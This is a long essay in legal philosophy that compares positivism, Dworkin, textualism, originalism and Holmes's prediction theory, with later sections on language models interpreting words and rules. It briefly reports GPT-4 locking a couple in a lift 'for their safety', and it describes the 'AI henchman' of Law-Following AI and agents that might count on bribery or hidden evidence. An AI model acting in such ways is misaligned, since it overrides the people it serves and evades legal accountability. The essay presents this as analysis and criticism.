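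An interpretivist would ask which principles best fit and justify English consumer law as a whole. Here the judges could find two purposes in their sources. In *Aziz*, the court's adviser, Advocate General Kokott, said that the requirement of good faith limited the directive's intrusion on freedom of contract, while the court stressed the consumer's weak position. Dworkin could say that judges who weigh these purposes differently disagree about what would justify the law, and so partly about morality. He would add that, as with the speed limit, even the opening steps depend on a moral premise.

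The majority could have written almost every paragraph of their opinion on any of the three theories. On each, they would have had to decide whether the landowner's interest was legitimate and who should bear the risk of a queue. The theories differ more over what Mr Beavis's lawyer could have told him in 2013. An exclusive positivist would have said that the law was still open, while Dworkin or an inclusive positivist would have said that the law probably already determined whether he had a right, and that the difficulty was knowing the answer.

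A judge's theory might affect her reasoning where the purposes conflict. A positivist who follows Shapiro would look for evidence of how much protection the directive's makers intended. Dworkin's judge would also ask which balance treats both sides best.

### Jiménez's case for positivist judges

Jiménez thinks that judges and lawyers should describe their work in positivist terms, even when they reason morally. In his view, a lawmaker who puts "unfair" into a statute authorises limited moral reasoning, and the law then contains moral language but not morality. Adams draws the same distinction by comparing law to English, which has words for cruelty and fairness even though nobody thinks that morality is part of English. He still holds that a person must reason morally to understand what a law that uses moral terms requires, which exclusive positivists deny.

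Jiménez distinguishes a foundational concept, which captures what a thing really is, from an operative concept, which people in some field use when they think and talk about it. American doctors in the 1950s, for example, may have used "woman" to mean a biologically female human being, whether or not that is the right account of what a woman is. Because philosophers are deadlocked over the foundational concept of law, Jiménez doesn't claim to have discovered it and asks which operative concept judges and lawyers in today's liberal democracies ought to use. Even someone who agrees with Dworkin's *Justice for Hedgehogs* that law is a branch of political morality could accept his answer, because how judges should think is a moral question.

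He offers four moral grounds for choosing positivism. The first is that people who disagree deeply about justice still have to buy houses, marry and settle disputes, and judges help them best by keeping those disagreements out of decisions about what the law is. This argument is persuasive for a rule like a speed limit, but it counts equally against writing "unfair" into a statute, since the judges in *ParkingEye* disagreed about fairness.

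Majority rule provides an answer to that difficulty. On Jiménez's view, elected lawmakers decide whether judges will reason morally. If lawmakers dislike the results, they can replace the word "unfair" with a fixed maximum charge. If moral reasoning were always part of identifying the law, judges could reason morally whatever the legislature had written.

Jiménez's argument about unjust laws starts from a statute that excludes same-sex couples from marriage, in a country whose constitution gives judges no accepted way around it. A positivist judge who hates the statute will still say that a same-sex couple cannot legally marry. A judge who follows Dworkin may find that they can. The couple would prefer the second judge, but Jiménez thinks she has made the law look better than it is and hidden what needs reform. He adds that judges with much worse moral views could use the same method. A follower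 of Dworkin can answer that the first judge misread the law, but that doesn't remove the risk that worries Jiménez.

Jiménez's last argument uses Dworkin's own ideal of integrity against him. If every judge works out for herself which principles justify the whole legal system, judges with different politics will find different principles, and the state will not act on a coherent set. Jiménez thinks coherence is more likely if judges avoid questions of political morality. Dworkin could reply that judges who stick to the sources may apply statutes that rest on conflicting principles.

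Jiménez accepts that all four grounds depend on predictions about how judges would behave. He grants that judges should use a non-positivist concept when they have similar moral views, are at least as likely as citizens to be right, can agree with others on what counts as being right, and respond to the public's moral concerns better than the legislature does. He thinks these conditions rarely occur together.

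### Whether this only relabels what judges do

A critic can say that Jiménez has changed only the vocabulary, because in a hard case a positivist judge and a judge who follows Dworkin will both turn to moral principles and differ only about whether to call those principles law.

Jiménez answers that the vocabulary affects conduct because most judges believe that they should apply the law, not legislate. A judge who accepts positivism will therefore try to decide as much as possible on grounds the sources supply, and will notice when she has run out of them. He also thinks that critics exaggerate how often the grounds run out. A legal system may have a general rule for cases nobody foresaw, such as the rule that conduct is permitted unless the criminal law forbids it.

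*ParkingEye* suggests how such a difference could arise. A burden of proof works rather like that general rule, since it gives a result when the other materials do not. A judge who wanted to avoid making law might have relied on it, as Toulson did, instead of deciding for herself that the terms were reasonable. This is only a possibility, since nothing shows that Toulson was more of a positivist than his colleagues, and they could say they had correctly applied the test in *Aziz*.

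Jiménez also answers that changing the description would be worthwhile even if judges decided every case as before. Readers could then see where a judge had applied a source and where she had made a moral choice, and hold her to account for the choice. The benefit seems real but modest, since Lord Hodge, without first adopting a theory of law, told his readers that he was making a value judgment.

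These answers rebut the charge of relabelling as far as it concerns what judges do and how openly they do it. They don't show that fairness plays no part in determining what Mr Beavis legally owed, and Jiménez's argument about operative concepts doesn't settle that question either.

### Speaking from an outlook one does not share

Raz gave lawyers another way to use moral language without committing themselves to the moral views it expresses. For example, a meat-eater may tell a vegetarian friend that he shouldn't eat a certain dish because it contains meat. She is saying what follows from an outlook she does not hold, and is not claiming that eating meat is wrong. She is also not reporting what vegetarians think about the dish, since they may all be mistaken about what is in it.

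Raz called this a detached statement. His other example was a Catholic expert on rabbinical law who advises an Orthodox Jewish friend. The expert can correctly tell his friend what he must do without believing that anybody has a religious duty to do it. Raz thought lawyers often speak this way. An anarchist lawyer can tell a client that she has a duty to pay a tax, meaning a duty from the legal point of view.

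This explains how the lawyer who believes in keeping every bargain can reason from moral premises she rejects and still correctly advise that a gym's term is unfair.

Difficulties arise when people disagree about the outlook itself. Many Jews of Ashkenazi descent do not eat rice at Passover, and many Sephardi Jews do. An outsider can resolve this by asking which tradition her friend follows. Mr Beavis's lawyer could not settle what was fair in this way, because a court has to give one answer to a driver and a company who may disagree about fairness. She could say that the charge binds him if keeping clear bargains matters most, and that it does not if protecting the weaker party matters most. Both statements would be detached and both might be correct, but he would still not know whether he owed £85.

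To tell him, she would need a source that ranks the two outlooks, a prediction of what the judges will do, or her own judgment about which outlook is better. Sources are sometimes enough. Lord Bingham had said in an earlier unfair-terms case that a supplier must not take advantage of a consumer's necessity or inexperience. As such rulings accumulate, "fairness in English consumer law" becomes more like rabbinical law, in that an expert can learn its outlook from texts. Where the rulings conflict or do not cover the case, a detached adviser can still describe the alternatives, but she cannot choose between them from that detached position.

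### Agreeing on a result without a theory

A court's members may not share an outlook either, but they still have to decide cases. In his 1995 article "Incompletely Theorized Agreements", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how they can. People who disagree about the deepest moral questions can often agree on the outcome of a particular case and on a fairly modest principle to explain it. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species for its own sake and another because it might yield a medicine, and both can support the same ruling without settling whose reason is right.

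The majority opinion in *ParkingEye* fits this description. A judge who cares most about consent could rely on the fact that drivers read the signs and chose to park. A judge who cares most about good consequences could rely on the parking spaces the charge kept free. One who cares about personal responsibility could point out that every driver controlled when he left. The opinion mentions all three and never ranks them.

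Sunstein saw several advantages in deciding cases without a grand theory. Judges have little time and no special training in philosophy. A party can lose a case without being told that his whole view of life is mistaken. Later judges can change course more easily when their predecessors have not committed them to such a theory. Sunstein thus found Hercules less useful than Dworkin did, since a judge who compares her case with earlier ones can often avoid the largest questions.

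People can also agree on an abstract standard but disagree about how it applies to cases. Legislators can all vote against "unfair" terms without having the same terms in mind, leaving judges to resolve those disagreements. The judges may agree about a particular charge for different reasons.

Dworkin replied in a 1997 essay, "In Praise of Theory", that a judge cannot decide in advance how much theory she will need. She may start with a modest principle, but if someone shows that it conflicts with another part of the law, she has to look for a deeper principle to resolve the conflict. Toulson's dissent was a challenge of this kind, since he argued that the majority's approach gave too little weight to the special protection consumers were supposed to have. The six judges in the majority could decide the case without a shared theory of fairness, but to show that Toulson was wrong, they would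 have had to say why a clear bargain should count for more than that protection, or why the two did not conflict.

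## Whether textualism and originalism keep moral judgment out

Jiménez wants judges to rely on legal sources as long as those sources supply an answer. Two methods popular with American judges are meant to get more answers from the sources. Under textualism, judges read a statute by the ordinary meaning of its words rather than by its makers' aims or its results. Under originalism, they read a constitution by the meaning it had when it was adopted. Antonin Scalia, who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1986 to 2016, defended both methods in *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System*, lectures he gave at Princeton in 1995. He published them in 1997 in *A Matter of Interpretation*, with replies by Dworkin and others.

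Scalia thought that judges should not ask what a legislature privately intended. He thought it tyrannical to bind people by what lawmakers meant but did not say, just as it was when the emperor Nero reportedly posted his edicts high up on pillars, where people could hardly read them. He also thought that the search for intention lets in the judge's own morals, because a judge who has to work out what lawmakers meant, apart from what they wrote, will ask what a wise person would have meant and answer with whatever she thinks best. Judge Earl's imaginary lawmaker in *Riggs v. Palmer* is an example.

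Scalia's main example was *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892). A federal statute banned bringing foreigners into the country under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired an English rector. The Supreme Court admitted that the words covered him, and that the statute's exceptions for actors, lecturers, singers and servants suggested that Congress meant to include everyone else. It still ruled for the church, reasoning that Congress had only manual labour in mind, and spent the last seven pages of its opinion describing America as a religious nation. Scalia thought that the church had plainly broken the law, and that it was not the courts' job to decide which statutes are foolish and rewrite them.

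In its strongest form, Scalia's claim is that a judge can identify the law by finding facts, as exclusive positivism requires. Congress's records show which words it passed, and how people used those words at the time shows what a reasonable reader would have taken them to mean. Scalia did not think this made judging mechanical, since applying "the freedom of speech" to loudspeaker trucks or television takes judgment. But he thought this judgment was about language and history, and that a judge could exercise it while disliking the result.

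### Choosing the method

Scalia's reasons for adopting textualism are moral. He argued that letting a law's meaning depend on what the lawgiver meant, rather than on what he announced, is incompatible with democracy and even with fair government. Someone who wants courts to serve a statute's purpose, or to avoid unjust results, has moral reasons too. In *Virtues and Verdicts*, his New Republic review of Dworkin's *Justice in Robes*, Sunstein agrees with Dworkin that nobody can defend a theory of constitutional interpretation without moral or political argument.

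This does not yet refute Scalia, because people can choose a method for moral reasons and then apply it without making moral judgments. Two football teams may want a neutral referee because they care about fairness, but the referee can decide whether the ball crossed the line without thinking about fairness. Sunstein similarly argues against Dworkin that judges who know their moral judgment is unreliable have a good moral reason to adopt a method that gives them little chance to use it.

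Judges disagree about which method of interpretation to use, and the method affects what they take the law to be. Burger and Powell read the Endangered Species Act differently because they disagreed about how much an absurd result should count. If only a moral argument can show which of them was right, then working out what the Act required depended on a moral argument, even if each judge had settled the question for himself years earlier. Law & Liberty's *A Neo Dworkinian Argument for Originalism* accepts Dworkin's tests of fit and justification and uses them to argue for originalism. An originalist who argues this way concedes that the choice of method is partly moral.

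William Baude and Stephen Sachs, two American law professors, try to avoid the concession. Baude's 2015 article "Is Originalism Our Law?" argues that American officials already treat the original meaning of the Constitution as the ultimate test of constitutional law, and Sachs argues the same. They hold that American law is the law of the founders together with whatever changes people have lawfully made since, for example by amendment. They point out that the Supreme Court rarely claims a power to depart from the original Constitution, even in decisions that look like departures. When it held racially segregated schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), it called the historical evidence about the Fourteenth Amendment inconclusive rather than irrelevant.

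On Baude and Sachs's argument, originalism is a matter of social fact, so a judge can identify it as part of her country's law the way she identifies the speed limit. The same argument could lead to a different result in another country. Canadian courts call their constitution a living tree, and Justice Lamer gave the drafters' wishes little weight in the *Motor Vehicle Reference*, so the argument gives a Canadian judge no ground for originalism.

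It is much less clear that Baude and Sachs have described American practice correctly. Scalia himself complained that lawyers and judges in constitutional cases rarely discuss what the text originally meant. On statutes, he quoted the legal scholars Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who wrote that American courts have no "consistently applied theory of statutory interpretation". If he was right, official practice alone could not have made textualism the law in 1995. Baude and Sachs can answer that they are describing a deeper commitment, which shows in what judges feel they must explain away rather than in how they usually argue. That may be so, but it makes the theory hard to test, since a judge who never mentions original meaning counts as an originalist as long as she does not disown it. Where judges disagree about the deeper commitment itself, the theory also faces Dworkin's puzzle about theoretical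 disagreement.

### Cruel and unusual punishments

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". The Supreme Court settled on an approach to it only in 1958 (Ryan 2024, *Death of Evolving Standards of Decency*). It held in *Trop v. Dulles* that the amendment takes its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society".

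The Court has usually applied this test in two steps, looking for a national consensus, mainly in state laws, and then using its own judgment. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) it abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. The majority counted 30 states that did not allow such executions, including 12 that had no death penalty at all. Scalia, dissenting, left those 12 out and objected that 18 of the remaining 38 states were not even a majority. Even the first step therefore required a decision about which states to count. Scalia had already complained in *God's Justice and Ours*, an essay in *First Things*, that the Court sometimes imposed limits on executions before most states had adopted them.

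Scalia thought the test defeats the purpose of a bill of rights, which is to stop later generations from taking rights away. In his view, people who adopt one know that societies sometimes "rot" instead of maturing. He also thought the Constitution plainly permits capital punishment, because the Fifth Amendment refers to capital crimes and says that nobody shall be deprived of life without due process of law.

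Dworkin replied that Scalia had confused what the amendment's framers said with what they expected to follow from it. Pomona College's *Dworkin vs. Scalia* (2020), a set of course notes, explains the distinction with the example of a boss who tells an employee to hire the best person for the job, expecting that to be his nephew. If someone else is better qualified, the employee follows the instruction by hiring that person, even if the boss is surprised. Dworkin called the view that follows the framers' words semantic originalism, and the view that follows their predictions expectation originalism. People in 1791 expected executions to continue, but under semantic originalism the amendment forbids them if they are in fact cruel and unusual.

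In his reply, Scalia accepted the distinction and called himself a semantic originalist. He agreed that the amendment is abstract and forbids some punishments unknown in 1791, such as torture with an electric cattle prod. But he thought that it refers to what people at the time judged cruel. On this view, an interpreter has to ask what they would have said about a cattle prod, and a historian is better placed to answer that than a philosopher. Dworkin thought that the amendment refers to cruelty itself, which leaves each generation to work out what is cruel.

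Scalia and Dworkin disagreed about whether the words "cruel and unusual" in the Eighth Amendment refer to a social fact or a moral one. If Scalia was right, a judge can apply the amendment by making what Raz called detached statements, reasoning from an outlook she need not share. But she may then have to uphold punishments she finds immoral. In 1790, for example, federal law punished theft with up to 39 lashes. In a 1989 lecture defending originalism as "the lesser evil", Scalia admitted that he could not imagine himself upholding a sentence of flogging. He later withdrew the admission and said that flogging would be stupid but not unconstitutional. The later answer is consistent with originalism, and it shows that the method can keep a judge's morals out if she is willing to accept the results.

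As a point about language, Dworkin seems to have the better argument. A mother who tells her children not to be cruel to the cat is not forbidding only what she now considers cruel. If she learns that a collar she bought is hurting the cat, she will think her own rule forbids the collar. Scalia's best argument for the dated reading relies on the purpose of entrenching rights, not on the words alone. Sunstein points out that if Dworkin is arguing on the originalists' terms, the answer depends on the historical question of whether people in 1791 understood the clause as stating an abstract principle, and he thinks Dworkin was too confident about this.

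If historians found that readers at the time took the ban on cruel punishments to forbid whatever is truly cruel, an originalist judge would have to decide what is truly cruel. A review of Scalia's book in The New Republic (1997) gives similar examples. Thomas Cooley, a leading nineteenth-century authority on the Constitution, found in at least half a dozen of its clauses a general principle that laws restricting economic liberty must serve the public interest. If readers at the time agreed with him, a judge who follows the original meaning has to decide what the public interest is. Originalism therefore excludes moral judgment only from clauses whose original meaning does not call for it.

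Integrity limits the moral reasoning that Dworkin's reading allows. A judge who believes that justice demands equal wealth, for example, may not read this into the guarantee of equal protection, because it fits neither the rest of the Constitution nor American practice. But Dworkin's *The Arduous Virtue of Fidelity* (1997) allows that integrity might sometimes require a result that contradicts the best reading of the text taken by itself. Reason (1997), a libertarian magazine, said that he did not mean it when he called himself a kind of textualist. The magazine was partly right, since Dworkin treated the text as one essential ingredient, while Scalia treated it as the law.

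### Where the words give no answer

Some originalists distinguish interpretation from construction. Interpretation means finding out what the words communicated, and construction means giving them legal effect, which includes deciding cases that the words leave open. A judge who asks what "the freedom of speech" meant in 1791 is interpreting. If the historical meaning is too vague to settle whether a town may ban loudspeaker trucks at night, she has to construct a rule. Keith Whittington, Randy Barnett and Lawrence Solum have defended versions of the distinction, and those who accept it generally admit that construction can involve moral or political choices. On their view, originalism allows moral judgment, but only in cases that the original meaning leaves open.

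Other originalists hope to fill the gaps with further legal rules. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argue that judges should resolve unclear provisions by the interpretive rules that lawyers used when the provisions were adopted. This works only where those rules gave definite answers. Textualists have widened the gaps in statutes by refusing to treat committee reports and debates as authority. Scalia had good reasons to distrust such material, which lobbyists sometimes wrote to influence courts. He quoted a 1982 exchange in which the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee admitted that he had not finished reading his own committee's report. Still, a report can be evidence, however poor, of what Congress was trying to do, which is a social fact. A judge who may not use it has less to go on when the text doesn't settle the case.

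Courts also have the absurdity doctrine, under which they may disregard or modify a clear provision if applying it would lead to a result "that no reasonable person could endorse" (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*). Scalia accepted only a narrower power to correct drafting errors. If a statute has "defendant" where only "plaintiff" makes sense, a judge may correct it, because the reader can see that the drafter used the wrong word. He insisted that this is quite different from correcting a law that goes too far.

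Scalia found the line hard to keep to in *Green v. Bock Laundry Machine* (1989). Paul Green, a prisoner on work release, lost an arm in a machine at a car wash and sued its manufacturer, which told the jury about his convictions. A federal rule let judges exclude such evidence if it would unfairly harm "the defendant". Read literally, the rule protected a company being sued but not the person suing it. Scalia agreed with his colleagues that this would be absurd and that "defendant" must mean a criminal defendant. But nothing in the rule's wording showed a clerical error. The literal reading is absurd because it treats the two sides of a civil case unequally for no reason, and that is a judgment about fairness, even if hardly anyone would dispute it.

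Judges also use canons of construction, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. Many only describe how people use language. If a sign says that children under 12 enter free, readers understand that a child of 13 must pay. Other canons favour a particular result. The rule of lenity resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in favour of the accused, and another rule resolves ambiguity in treaties with Native Americans in their favour. Scalia called these "dice-loading rules" and thought them a lot of trouble for an honest textualist, since nobody can say how ambiguous a statute must be before they apply. He kept lenity mainly because of its age, though he acknowledged the principle behind it, that nobody should be criminally liable for what the law does not clearly forbid.

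Textualists have had to defend newer canons. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, called such doctrines "get-out-of-text-free cards". A defender can say that a sensible reader expects Congress to speak clearly about large matters, so the canon only describes ordinary communication. If it does more than that, it promotes a view about how power should be divided between Congress and agencies, which needs justification.

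### Vermeule's case for open moral reading

Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, thinks that judges should stop trying to hide their moral judgments. In *Common Good Constitutionalism* (2022) he argues that enacted texts are only one part of law, which also includes general principles of justice, and that officials should read the texts in light of those principles. He holds that the aim of law is the common good, which includes peace, justice, health and economic security. He adopts Dworkin's tests of fit and justification but rejects the liberal morality that Dworkin used in applying them.

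Vermeule argues that originalists also rely on moral judgment. To apply "cruel" or "equal protection", a judge has to decide how abstractly to describe the original meaning, and history often supports more than one description. An originalist who picks one makes a moral choice and attributes it to the founders. Vermeule would still limit how much judges decide by moral reasoning. Principles of justice leave many details open, such as the exact speed limit, and he holds that lawmakers and agencies should settle these and that judges should usually respect their decisions.

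In a 2023 review, "The 'Common-Good' Manifesto", Baude and Sachs object mainly that Vermeule describes how he would like officials to read the Constitution without showing that American law directs them to read it that way. A positivist would find this decisive, but Vermeule rejects the premise that official practice alone determines what the law is.

Scalia's 1995 argument against a changing constitution is more useful here because it does not assume positivism. He asked whether judges who let morality guide their reading should consult opinion polls, Hume or Aristotle, and predicted that they would never agree. Dworkin and Vermeule support his prediction, since they use nearly the same method and reach opposite conclusions about abortion. Vermeule can fairly reply that textualists also disagree, and that their disagreements sometimes conceal moral ones. But this shows only that textualists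 rely on moral judgment at certain points. A method that relies on it at fewer points may still be worth having, and how much moral judgment textualism excludes is partly an empirical question.

### Whether the method changes votes

Textualist judges sometimes vote for results they dislike. In 1989 Scalia joined a five-to-four majority holding that the First Amendment protects people who burn the American flag, although he despised them. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch, a conservative and a textualist, held that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to fire people for being gay or transgender. The Act bans discrimination "because of" sex. An employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would not fire a woman for being attracted to men, has treated him worse because of his sex.

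*Bostock* also shows how far textualists can disagree. The three dissenters claimed to be following the ordinary meaning of the same words, and said that nobody in 1964 would have understood the Act as Gorsuch and the other five justices in the majority did. Gorsuch replied, much as Dworkin had replied to Scalia, that lawmakers' words can have consequences nobody expected. In *Smith v. United States* (1993), a man had offered his gun in exchange for cocaine, and the statute added years to the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm during a drug crime. Six justices thought that he had used it. Scalia thought that to use a gun means to use it as a weapon, just as someone who asks whether you use a cane is asking whether you walk with one, not whether you have hung one on the wall.

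Systematic studies offer little evidence that textualism constrains judges. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Sunstein and three colleagues examined thousands of federal appeals court votes and found that Democratic appointees voted for the liberal side about 52 per cent of the time and Republican appointees about 40 per cent. Their figures do not separate textualists from other judges, so they show how large a gap a neutral method would have to close, but not whether textualism closes it. James Brudney and Corey Ditslear (2005) studied interpretive tools more directly, in over 600 Supreme Court employment cases, and concluded that the justices often used canons to support results that matched their politics. Iyer (2014), in *Fidelity to Original Meaning*, compared the opinions of Scalia and his fellow originalist Clarence Thomas and found that both had departed from their own principles.

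Consistent textualists are hard to find, which makes it difficult to test whether textualism keeps moral judgment out. Abbe Gluck and Richard Posner interviewed 42 federal appeals judges for a 2018 article. None would accept the label "textualist" without qualification, and all consulted legislative history.

One experiment supports part of what Scalia claimed. Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani (2010) asked nearly 1,000 law students about the meaning of statutes. The students' policy preferences strongly affected whether they said they found a statute ambiguous, but this bias disappeared when they were asked whether ordinary readers would agree on its meaning. Asking how other people use language, which is a matter of social fact, seems to keep out some of the reader's own views. But students answering a survey have little at stake, and a judge who learns that ordinary readers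 would disagree still has to decide the case.

### Asking a language model what words mean

Judges usually answer the question about ordinary readers by introspection or with dictionaries, and both are easy to use selectively. Kevin Newsom, a textualist judge on a federal appeals court, suggested another source in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). A landscaper in Alabama had installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's garden, a child had been injured on it, and the landscaper's insurer refused to defend him. One issue was whether installing a trampoline is "landscaping". The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom wrote separately that he had asked ChatGPT and another chatbot, and both had answered that it could be. He reasoned that because chatbots are trained on enormous amounts of everyday writing, their answers might be evidence of how people use words and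 might supplement dictionaries.

In a second opinion a few months later, Newsom asked three models ten times each what it means to restrain somebody physically. The answers varied in wording but broadly agreed. Repeating one question does not show whether rephrasing it would change the answers. Jonathan Choi tested this in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) and found that answers to legal questions depended heavily on the phrasing of the question, the choice of model and how the researcher converted the model's output into an answer.

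*Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models with people who had answered similar questions about legal texts. The models' answers were at best moderately correlated with the people's, which is too weak, according to the paper, for decisions about criminal law or civil rights. An earlier version of the study, titled *Not ready for the bench*, also reported that changing a question's format could lead a model to a wildly different conclusion. Newer models may match people better, but a judge would still have to choose a model and a wording. If several choices are defensible and give different answers, she can pick the answer she prefers, as a judge can with dictionaries.

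A chatbot's answers also may not measure usage at all, because after a model has learned from ordinary writing, its developer trains it further to give helpful and acceptable answers. Choi found evidence that this later training partly explains why models estimate ordinary meaning poorly. Some developers base the later training on written principles full of moral language, which someone also has to interpret.

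### Reading the rules that govern an AI system

He and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and a legal scholar, studied how much interpretations of such principles vary. They open with an exchange in which they told GPT-4 to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm. When the model was told of a lockdown over a deadly virus, it shut a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

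For the main study, they took 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its AI model Claude and rewrote each as a rule. One rule required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". They drew 5,000 conversations from a public collection of exchanges between people and chatbots, and asked five openly available models to judge whether the chatbot had complied with the rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. The figure was over 85 per cent for the rule about humanity's benefit and for another about equality and fair treatment.

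The researchers then took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and gave the models 12 instructions, based on legal methods, for reading them. One resembled textualism and called for a narrow reading, another called for a broad reading in line with a rule's purpose, and ten came from more specific canons. The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction, so giving them a method made them more consistent. Many instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Without instructions, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though most read some rules narrowly, including one against offending non-Western cultures.

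In a second experiment, He and colleagues kept the methods and changed the rules. One model judged each conversation 12 times, once under each instruction. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all 12 judgments agree, about 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they divide equally. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that lowered the average entropy. For a rule that responses must "minimize overall threats to humanity", the average fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after the researchers changed it to require responses to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Seven people checked whether the revised rules still meant the same, and most of them saw no substantial change in the versions the researchers selected.

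Judgments can agree and still be wrong, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee that a revised rule matches its author's intention. Some of the gain also seems to come from making a rule easier to satisfy. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and degrading treatment, and the revision only forbids a response to "promote or condone" them. A neutral account of the Roman slave trade arguably breaks the first rule and clearly complies with the second. The revision reduced the average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027 because few everyday conversations come near promoting slavery. It kept the moral words, so a model that meets a difficult case still has to decide what counts as degrading.

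## Predicting what courts will do

A model might be able to predict whether a court would call a remark about slavery degrading even if it cannot determine whether the remark is degrading. Its developers could have it act on that prediction without answering the moral question. The gym member's lawyer could similarly estimate how likely a judge is to strike down the clause about the year's fees instead of asking herself whether it is fair. How a judge will rule is a social fact about the future, so prediction looks like a way to identify the law without moral judgment.

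### Holmes's bad man

In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, Holmes said that the object of legal study is prediction. Judges command the power of the state, and people pay lawyers to tell them when that power might be used against them. A lawyer describing a contract leaves out that his client wore a white hat when making it, because he foresees that the hat won't affect a court's decision.

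Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law "and nothing else" to look at it as a bad man would. The bad man cares nothing for his neighbours' morals, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. He therefore wants to know how the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to act, not whether a rule follows from reason or ethics. Holmes defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious." On this view, a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you break it.

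Holmes thought that moral words in the law, such as "malice", misled people. Three hundred years earlier, a parson had told his congregation about a man who had helped to torture a saint and died in torment. The man was alive, heard the sermon and sued. The judge told the jury that the parson was not liable because he had spoken without malice, meaning ill will. By Holmes's day, a speaker could be liable for some false statements without any ill will, but lawyers still called his conduct malicious. A lawyer who took the word in its moral sense would therefore have given him bad advice.

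Holmes thought judges made moral judgments. He said that behind the logical form of a decision lies a judgment about the worth of competing considerations, "often an inarticulate and unconscious judgment". A good forecaster therefore has to know what judges value, but on his view her prediction is not itself a moral judgment.

He also conflated predicting what will happen to a person with predicting how a court would rule on that person's case. An English driver doing 33 miles per hour on a street with a 30 limit will probably never see a magistrate, because police guidance generally recommends no action below 35. The first kind of prediction would make his driving lawful, and it has little to do with the speed limit, which a court would rule that he had broken.

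### Hart's objections

In *Persistent Questions*, the opening chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart remarked that nobody thinks it illuminating to define medicine as "a prediction of what doctors will do". A doctor can't find out how to treat a fever by predicting what she will prescribe. Likewise, telling a judge that the law is whatever she will say doesn't help her decide whether a term is unfair.

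Judges with a court above them can do some predicting. Bush (2023), who sits on a federal appeals court, describes his task on questions of state law as "to defer and to predict". But judges on the highest court have no higher court to predict. Even if they predicted one another's votes, each would still have to decide her own. Pomona College's class notes make a similar point about the legal realists, American writers who took up Holmes's idea. The realists held that decisions determine the law, but that view does not tell judges how to decide.

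Hart's other objection was that the prediction theory leaves out the internal point of view, the attitude of people who accept a rule as a standard for their own and others' conduct. Someone watching a junction could treat a red light as a sign that cars will probably stop, but drivers treat it as a reason to stop, and they criticise anyone who doesn't. Judges similarly cite a broken rule as their reason for punishing someone, which they couldn't do if the rule were only a prediction of the punishment.

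Hart also pointed out that a man may have a legal obligation even if he has bribed the court or fled the country and will certainly escape any sanction. If "obligation" meant that he was likely to suffer a sanction, it would be contradictory to say this, yet everyone understands it.

Hart accepted that people can often predict rulings, but he thought these predictions rely on judges taking the internal point of view. We can predict that a chess player will move her bishop diagonally because we know she accepts the rule about bishops.

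These objections defeat the claim that legal statements simply mean predictions. Whether Holmes made that claim is less clear. Luban's *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (1997) argues that Holmes overstated his conclusions because he liked radical rhetoric, and that later readers turned him into a forerunner of Hart or of the realists. As advice to lawyers, the lecture holds up fairly well against Hart's criticism, because a client can rely on a prediction of what a court will do without believing that the law consists of such predictions.

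### An agent that forecasts the ruling

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe and co-authors, proposes agents that refuse illegal orders, and it uses the bad man as an example of how they should not behave. It calls an agent an "AI henchman" if it obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its user too much, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't search his car. The article argues that agents should instead behave as if they took Hart's internal point of view, whatever mental states they have or lack.

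The article nevertheless considers prediction as a way for such an agent to learn what is lawful. This is consistent, because a law-following agent could forecast how a court that knew all the facts would rule, whereas a henchman forecasts what its user can get away with. The law-following agent could then refuse an unlawful order even when nobody would find out.

The alternative is for the agent to rely on its own reading of the law, which the article warns could lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions". Some American tax protesters have read the Constitution and concluded that nobody has to pay income tax. An agent might reach the same conclusion and act on it for thousands of users. An agent that predicted court rulings would not, because courts have consistently rejected the argument. Prediction also helps where the law is indeterminate, since a court will still give an answer.

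One limit is that courts almost never rule on whether certain laws have been broken. Under the *War Powers Resolution* of 1973, an American president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation from Congress must generally withdraw them within 60 days. Members of Congress have sued presidents over this, and courts have dismissed the suits without deciding whether the president broke the law. A military planning agent that forecast the ruling on day 61 would correctly predict another dismissal, but would not learn whether the operation was legal. The agent could instead predict how a court would rule if the court agreed to hear the case, but there are hardly any such rulings to learn from.

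A capable agent might also predict a favourable ruling because it planned to bribe the judge, frighten the jurors, hide evidence or lie under oath. *Law-Following AI* holds that an agent must not count on such methods, since they have no bearing on "whether the conduct would actually be legal". That is right, and Hart would have agreed. But "actually" implies that legality is something other than what the court will do.

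### Guessing at state law

*Law-Following AI* cites American federal courts as an example of people already making restricted predictions. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court held that federal courts hearing disputes between citizens of different states must apply state law, including the law in state courts' rulings. Where those rulings are inconclusive, a federal judge makes an "Erie guess", a prediction of how the state's highest court would rule.

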